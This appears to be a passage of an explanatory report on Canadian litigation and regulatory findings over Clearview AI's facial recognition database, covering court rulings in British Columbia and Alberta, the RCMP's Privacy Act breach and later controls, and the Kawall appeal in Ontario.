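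The appeal judges decided for themselves whether the province's law could constitutionally apply to Clearview. But on consent, purpose and the terms of the order, they asked only whether the commissioner's decision was reasonable, meaning that its reasons justified the result. The judgment is therefore a firmer authority on jurisdiction than on the meaning of "publicly available", which another decision-maker might reasonably interpret differently.

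Clearview's main argument on jurisdiction was that it had left British Columbia in July 2020. Justice Iyer, who wrote the judgment, replied that a regulator can still make orders about what a company did before it left. Jurisdiction over the following years was a harder question, because Clearview had no clients in the province but its crawler kept collecting faces there. By 2023 its database had grown to 30 billion images. The company called the collection in British Columbia incidental because its software gathered images regardless of location. Iyer concluded instead that a business that needs faces from everywhere, and says it cannot exclude British Columbia, depends on its access to the province.

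Clearview warned that, by this reasoning, a single photo of one person in British Columbia would bring a company under the province's law. Iyer answered that the case concerned systematic collection for profit, but did not say how much collection is enough. *Beyond BC* (2026), an analysis by the Canadian law firm BLG, describes the decision as upholding the "broad reach" of provincial privacy laws. Under a contrary ruling, any company collecting personal information with a global search tool could have escaped those laws by having no local clients.

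On consent, Iyer reasoned that "publication" must mean something similar to the magazines, books and newspapers that the regulation gives as examples. Their authors create most of the content, whereas users create most of what appears on social media. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia also rejected Clearview's claim that the act gives companies a right to use information equal to a person's right to protect it. It followed a federal appeal ruling against Facebook, which held that PIPEDA balances a person's right against a company's need. That could change, because the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear an appeal in *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*.

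The judges found the commissioner's account of Clearview's purpose accurate as well as reasonable. Selling to police does not turn a commercial purpose into law enforcement, and Iyer noted that Clearview had disclaimed responsibility for any prosecutions that followed. The judges also rejected the company's complaint that "best efforts", a standard it had offered to meet in 2020, was too vague to enforce.

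The British Columbia judges did not decide whether the consent rule itself violates freedom of expression. The commissioner had not addressed Clearview's Charter argument, and Iyer accepted this because courts use the Charter to interpret a statute only when its wording is ambiguous.

### Alberta's split decision

The Alberta Court of King's Bench decided that question on 8 May 2025. Scassa explains in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation* that Clearview made the constitutional claim as a fallback, arguing that the rule was unconstitutional if the commissioner's narrow reading of "publicly available" was right.

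Justice Feasby accepted both parts of that argument. He found that the commissioner had read the regulation reasonably, but that the regulation, combined with the consent requirement, restricted too much expression. The regulation excluded nearly everything on the internet, including material that people had posted without privacy settings, so it restricted ordinary search engines and other harmless uses as well as harmful ones. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, Feasby struck out the words "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper", so "publication" can now cover web pages that anyone may view.

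Clearview still lost, because Alberta's act has two separate requirements. According to McCarthy Tétrault's summary, a company generally needs consent and must also have a reasonable purpose, which the court called a "belt and suspenders" approach. Feasby found that mass scraping of faces for a commercial recognition service was not a reasonable purpose, because it amounted to mass surveillance, risked misidentifying people and harmed the privacy of people not suspected of a crime. Clearview could not separate Albertans' data from the rest of its database, and the court regarded that as a problem of the company's own making. The court gave Clearview 50 days to report on its compliance, including any steps like those it had agreed to in Illinois.

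The ruling addresses the comparison with search engines, which the commissioners had avoided in 2021. Feasby was willing to relax the consent rule for search engines, but would not let Clearview benefit, because of what it does with the photos. The privacy lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), who called the decision a "bombshell", reads it as letting search engines collect and use what people make public about themselves without restriction. That reading goes too far, since search engines must still have a reasonable purpose, a requirement that was enough to defeat Clearview. The exception also still seems to apply only where it is reasonable to assume that people supplied their own information, which would exclude many photos posted by others.

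In Alberta, the decision legally weakens the CCLA's claim that a public post does not imply consent to later uses, but not its objection to indexing millions of faces for police searches. The ruling may also have an effect outside the province, because the federal and British Columbia regulations use the same examples of magazines, books and newspapers. A legal commentary published by Mondaq calls the ruling "pretty strong support" for the view that the federal exception is also unconstitutional, although the ruling does not bind the federal commissioner. Nine months after Feasby's judgment, the British Columbia Court of Appeal cited it on other points but did not discuss its constitutional holding.

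### Cases still open

The Alberta ruling may not be final. OIPC Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021), the regulator's running record of the case, lists an appeal scheduled for 9 October 2026 but no result.

The case in Quebec has moved more slowly. In March 2025, the Court of Quebec partly granted Clearview's request to keep material in the case confidential. The court had not ruled on the order itself by 2 April 2026, according to *Scraping The Surface* (Davidson and Ariganello, 2026). The freedom of expression argument could matter more there, because Quebec's act has no exception for publicly available information that a judge could widen by deleting a few words.

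Clearview has also asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear an appeal from the British Columbia judgment. The court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) shows that the company applied on 20 April 2026, the commissioner and the province's attorney general responded on 20 May, and Clearview replied on 1 June. As of 4 June, the court had not announced whether it would take the case. If it refuses, the British Columbia order will stay in force. If it agrees, it could set a national rule on when scraping alone connects a foreign company to a province. It would have less lower-court analysis to draw on about freedom of expression, because the British Columbia courts never decided whether the consent rule was constitutional.

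## Whether police must check a supplier, and what controls followed

On 10 June 2021 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported that the RCMP, Clearview's only paying customer in Canada, had broken the Privacy Act. It reasoned that because Clearview had collected images of people's faces in breach of Canadian privacy law, the RCMP could not lawfully collect them from Clearview. The RCMP rejected that conclusion but agreed to all of the report's recommendations.

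The investigation began with a complaint from Charlie Angus, a member of Parliament, in late January 2020, before the RCMP had admitted using the tool. Angus worried that police might use it to identify people at Indigenous-led protests against resource projects, and wanted judges to oversee any such technology.

### Two readings of section 4

Under section 4 of the Privacy Act, the RCMP may collect personal information only if it relates to the force's programmes and activities, and nobody disputed that investigating crime is one of them. Daniel Therrien, then the federal privacy commissioner, interpreted the section as also requiring that the activity stay within the institution's legal authority and respect "the general rule of law". On that reading, police cannot contract with a company for information the company gathered illegally. Otherwise, Therrien argued, government institutions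 could advance their own work while rewarding companies that break privacy law.

The RCMP replied that section 4 does not expressly require it to confirm that a private supplier has the authority to collect the information it provides. It said it already had broad powers, under statute and common law, to gather information for investigations. It also said that it had no expertise in PIPEDA, which governs companies, and that it was unreasonable to make it guarantee a supplier's compliance. It accepted that "apparent unlawfulness" might limit what it could collect, but saw none here because Clearview had told it that all the images were publicly available.

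The RCMP's case is helped by the fact that no Canadian regulator had ruled on Clearview when the force bought its licences in October 2019. The four privacy commissioners later took almost a year to do so. Police also act on information from people who may have had no right to it, such as an employee who leaks a company's files. A rule that made every collection depend on the lawfulness of its source would bar police from using many ordinary tips.

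Therrien's rule applies only to companies that police choose to work with. A force that signs up for a service can ask how the supplier obtained its data, but the RCMP took no active steps to find out. Its defence also weakened on 21 February 2020, when the four regulators announced their investigation of Clearview. The federal commissioner recommended that the RCMP stop using the tool during the investigation, but the force continued to use it in child exploitation cases and other emergencies.

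The finding is still open to criticism because it implies that a force would breach section 4 if its supplier later turned out to have broken the law, even if the force had taken good legal advice about the supplier. A duty to make reasonable enquiries would be easier to defend, and the RCMP would have failed that too. Therrien also urged Parliament to amend the Privacy Act to clarify the obligation, which suggests that the existing wording leaves some room for the RCMP's reading.

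The CCLA accused the RCMP of "doubling down" on its interpretation to avoid accountability, and objected to police relying on private readings of the law when they acquire surveillance tools. The RCMP's record supports the objection, because the force did not assess its compliance with section 4 before it began using Clearview. Its legal argument therefore looks like a defence prepared afterwards.

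Therrien made no finding under the Charter but described the Waterfield test, which the RCMP should have considered. Courts use it to decide whether the common law authorises a police action. The action must fall within a police duty and be a justifiable use of the powers that go with that duty. Judges weigh how important the duty is, and how necessary and extensive the intrusion is. A search for an abused child might pass. But the RCMP could not show that it had applied even the first part of the test to most of its searches, because it could not say what they were for.

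### What the RCMP could account for

On 29 January 2020 the RCMP told the federal commissioner's office that it had not used Clearview, but its child exploitation centre had held two licences for three months. The RCMP later explained that none of the experts its privacy staff consulted in its Technical Investigative Services knew about the tool, although members in five divisions held 19 accounts between them.

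In the same reply, the RCMP promised to complete a privacy impact assessment before deploying facial recognition. From March to June, it filled in a checklist that helps institutions decide whether they need such an assessment. It gave the commissioner no evidence that it had started the assessment itself before Clearview left Canada in July.

In May 2020 the RCMP reported using Clearview 78 times: 19 to identify victims, 14 to locate known suspects who were evading police, and 45 to test it on members' own faces, other consenting people or objects. These figures relied partly on users' estimates. Clearview's records showed 521 searches, 33 of them from accounts labelled for victim identification.

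| Purpose | Uses reported by the RCMP | Searches logged by Clearview | Searches per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim identification | 19 | 33 | 1.7 |
| Everything else | 59 | 488 | 8.3 |
| Total | 78 | 521 | 6.7 |

The RCMP explained that one use could involve several searches, such as searches with photos of the same child at different ages or in different lighting. Therrien thought the totals could conceivably be reconciled, but held that this possibility did not account for the searches. If Clearview's labels are reliable, the example about children explains very little of the gap, because almost all of it is in the other accounts.

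Repeated testing is a more likely explanation. In May 2022, Chief Superintendent Gordon Sage told the House of Commons ethics committee that many RCMP members had been testing the technology to see whether it worked, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Testing would also fit Toronto, where nearly half of the searches were not for an investigation. But the RCMP had not required members to keep records of searches outside investigations, so nobody can confirm this explanation.

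By Therrien's count, about 6 per cent of the searches appeared to be for victim identification, and the RCMP had not accounted for about 85 per cent. The 85 per cent seems to come from subtracting 78 uses from 521 searches, which treats each use as a single search. Counting all 33 logged victim searches would lower it only to 82 per cent. Therrien could not say with confidence that the unexplained searches were for professional purposes. Angus's question about protesters therefore has no firm answer. The commissioner reported no such use, but the records are not enough to rule it out.

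The RCMP has also given different figures for how many investigations used Clearview, though they may count different things. In February 2020 it said its child exploitation centre had used Clearview in 15 cases, but Sage told the committee that members had used it in three. An RCMP witness described one case in which facial recognition identified a victim whom investigators around the world had sought for nine or ten years. When Jean-Denis Garon, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked for unredacted documents, the head of the child exploitation centre, André Boileau, replied that two lawsuits against the RCMP might limit what it could release, according to openparliament.ca.

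The CCLA called all this "obfuscation", which implies intent. Therrien instead blamed "serious and systemic gaps" in the RCMP's ability to track what its members were collecting. The best evidence for obfuscation is that the RCMP still had full access to Clearview in May 2020 and, by its own account, could track individual searches until July. It could have checked the log, but gave a much lower figure. That shows at least carelessness towards a regulator, but doesn't prove that the RCMP meant to mislead.

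### The controls the RCMP promised

On 5 March 2020, six days after the commissioner announced the investigation, the RCMP issued its first restrictions on Clearview. Members could use facial recognition only in urgent circumstances, to identify victims of child sexual exploitation or where someone faced an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A senior officer had to approve each request. The force later centralised its Clearview accounts and began auditing searches. The March rules came close to the narrow exception that the child abuse cases could justify, but the RCMP issued them more than four months after the searches began.

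Therrien gave the RCMP 12 months to build broader controls. The force agreed to train everyone who could approve new ways of collecting personal information, track such collection nationally and complete any necessary assessment before collection began. It also agreed to set clear rules on who could approve a tool and to monitor for unauthorised use. Although it had just called it unreasonable to have to assess whether suppliers complied with Canadian privacy law, it agreed to do that too.

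The RCMP assigned much of this work to its National Technology Onboarding Program, a unit launched in March 2021. Officials told the ethics committee that the unit would screen proposals through questionnaires and build an inventory of tools, according to openparliament.ca. When it published the unit's first report, the RCMP announced that staff must consult the unit before testing, buying or deploying any tool intended mainly to collect or use personal information in investigations. It matters that the rule covers tests, because most of the RCMP's Clearview accounts were trials.

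Therrien told the committee in 2022 that the RCMP was making good progress but would probably not implement everything within the year, according to openparliament.ca. The RCMP's *Audit of Emerging Investigative Technologies* (2023) found that the force's oversight of new tools was fragmented and concentrated on expensive projects. Such oversight could easily miss a free trial. But the audit covered only up to December 2021 and left out certain facial recognition tools because of legal proceedings, so it gives little evidence of how well the new unit worked.

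A more direct test came in February 2024, when Therrien's successor, Philippe Dufresne, reported on Project Wide Awake, in which the RCMP used commercial tools to collect information from the internet (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Special Report to Parliament*, 2024). According to Global News, Dufresne found that the RCMP had "failed to conduct due diligence" on whether the information supplied through one of these tools, Babel X, had been legally collected. The Tyee's *RCMP Web Surveillance Methods Blasted Privacy Commissioner* (2024) adds that the RCMP had also broken the rules of its own onboarding programme.

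The dispute over suppliers had returned. In 2021 the RCMP disputed the breach but accepted all the recommendations, whereas in 2024 it also rejected recommendations to be more open about its surveillance suppliers. Its promise to check suppliers was supposed to make the legal disagreement less important, but the Babel X finding shows why a clear statutory duty to do so would still be useful.

The onboarding unit has done some of what the RCMP promised. The RCMP's *Transparency Blueprint* reports that the unit had assessed 28 technologies, giving priority to those that were intrusive or used artificial intelligence. It explains three tools in detail: drones, devices that imitate mobile phone towers, and software that secretly extracts data from a suspect's phone or computer. It also reports that the force used that software on 49 devices in 32 investigations between 2017 and 2022. The RCMP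 could probably publish similar figures for facial recognition searches, since it has done so for one of its most secretive techniques.

The RCMP promised to later publish documents on facial recognition and summaries of some assessments. In June 2026, its *National Technology Onboarding Program* page listed two publications, the blueprint and a description of the tools that the child exploitation centre uses. It listed no separate publication on facial recognition and no assessment summaries. The public can see that the unit exists and what standards it applies, but has little information to judge its decisions.

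### Police guidance and the parliamentary study

The Privacy Act finding applied only to the RCMP, but Therrien published it with draft guidance for police across Canada. The draft advised forces to make sure that facial recognition suppliers had lawful authority to collect the information in their databases and did not use police data for other purposes. Police would need a specific objective supported by evidence, not just a general belief that the technology was useful. They would also have to review any match before detaining, investigating or charging someone.

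These principles address much of the CCLA's complaint, although guidance is weaker than the halt the CCLA sought in February 2021. The CCLA still took part in the consultation, which it called "an essential opportunity" for the public to discuss what should change.

The ethics committee heard from both the CCLA and the RCMP, whose witnesses said facial recognition should be targeted, limited in time and verified by trained experts, according to openparliament.ca. In October 2022 the committee recommended a moratorium, with an exception, on the use of facial recognition by federal police and Canadian industry, according to Biometric Update. This brought the committee close to the CCLA's position, but the moratorium would not cover municipal forces such as Toronto's, whose officers had run more than five times as many Clearview searches as the RCMP.

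Police remained interested in the technology after the recommendation. The RCMP had stopped using two other face-matching tools, Traffic Jam and Spotlight, in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Canadian police reveal face biometrics tools used for missing persons investigations*. CP24's *RCMP lifts veil on use of emerging technologies to fight crime* (2024) reported that by September 2024 the RCMP planned to use face matching to sort large collections of images and videos. The RCMP said it would do this only with evidence it had lawfully obtained in an investigation. This use is much more limited than searching the internet for an unknown person, but the RCMP also expected to use facial recognition to identify suspects and victims in the future.

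Local forces were making similar changes, and more publicly than in 2019. In December 2021, Toronto's Police Services Board asked the public to comment on a draft policy for artificial intelligence. The RCMP's auditors noted that Edmonton police announced a facial recognition contract in 2022 and published answers to likely questions. This openness answers part of the CCLA's criticism because outsiders can object to a tool they know about, although it doesn't give them the power to refuse it.

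In December 2025 the Law Commission of Ontario (2025), which recommends legal reforms, described "considerable and growing interest" in facial recognition among Canadian governments and police. The province's privacy commissioner had already issued guidance on using it with mugshot databases. According to Biometric Update's *Ontario privacy commissioner addresses police facial recognition mugshot programs*, the commissioner acknowledged in the guidance that the lawfulness of these programmes, including under the Charter, was still unsettled.

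### The Kawall appeal

Part of that question has since reached an appeal court in an Ontario criminal case. The case concerns a photograph that police took themselves and does not involve Clearview.

A police officer photographed Keenan Kawall face to face in a parking lot, without any basis for suspecting an offence, according to the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *CCLA Intervenes in Kawall appeal* (2026). About three weeks later, a low-quality video showed two suspects in an offence. Police identified one and linked the other to the photo of Kawall because the suspect had "the same height and same hair" and had interacted with the first man.

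Police then ran the photo through facial recognition software, which produced 193 candidates, according to the Court of Appeal for Ontario's decision in *R. v. Kawall* (2026). They compared photographs manually and selected Kawall. They continued investigating the aggravated assault and eventually obtained a warrant to search Kawall's address for clothing like the suspect's. Nearly all of the candidates must have been other people, which shows how much can depend on human judgment after the software has finished.

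Kawall argued at trial that taking the photo violated section 8 of the Charter. At the time, an Ontario regulation against carding barred police, with some exceptions, from collecting identifying information without a person's informed consent. The trial judge found that the officer had broken the regulation but had not violated section 8, mainly because Kawall was in a public place. Several video cameras were already recording there, and the officer had not taken the photo with facial recognition in mind.

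The CCLA intervened in the appeal and called the police conduct "technological carding". It argued that an officer who can later identify someone from a photo does not need to ask for identification, so the encounter affects the person much as ordinary carding would. The comparison fits this case much better than it fitted the mugshot system Bryant criticised in 2019, because police recorded Kawall in person without suspecting an offence.

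The trial judge's finding about the officer's intention is an obstacle to the CCLA's argument, but perhaps not a decisive one. The CCLA wants judges to consider what police can do with a photo, whatever the officer planned when taking it. Taken too far, that argument could make every police photograph of a street a search. The CCLA avoids this result by stressing that the officer photographed Kawall directly to compile information about him, which differs from general video surveillance or photographing a passer-by in the background.

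On 27 February 2026, Associate Chief Justice Fairburn allowed the CCLA to argue that using facial recognition on an unlawfully obtained photo could breach section 8. She refused to let it argue that the technology worsens bias and discrimination in policing, calling this "a step too far". The trial record had no evidence on this, and Kawall's side had declined to pursue racial bias when the trial judge raised it. Fairburn would not let the CCLA use academic studies in place of evidence tested in court, or add a new issue less than three weeks before the hearing.

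Because of that refusal, a defendant who wants to rely on unequal error rates will probably need expert evidence at trial, preferably about the software that police used in that case. The refusal was not a finding that the technology is fair. Fairburn also noted that neither side had challenged the constitutionality of facial recognition itself and that the record could not support conclusive findings about it. Even a victory for Kawall would therefore be unlikely to decide whether police may search a database like Clearview's.

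The court scheduled the appeal for 17 March 2026, and the CCLA reported that week that it had made its submissions. The court appears not to have issued a judgment by early December.
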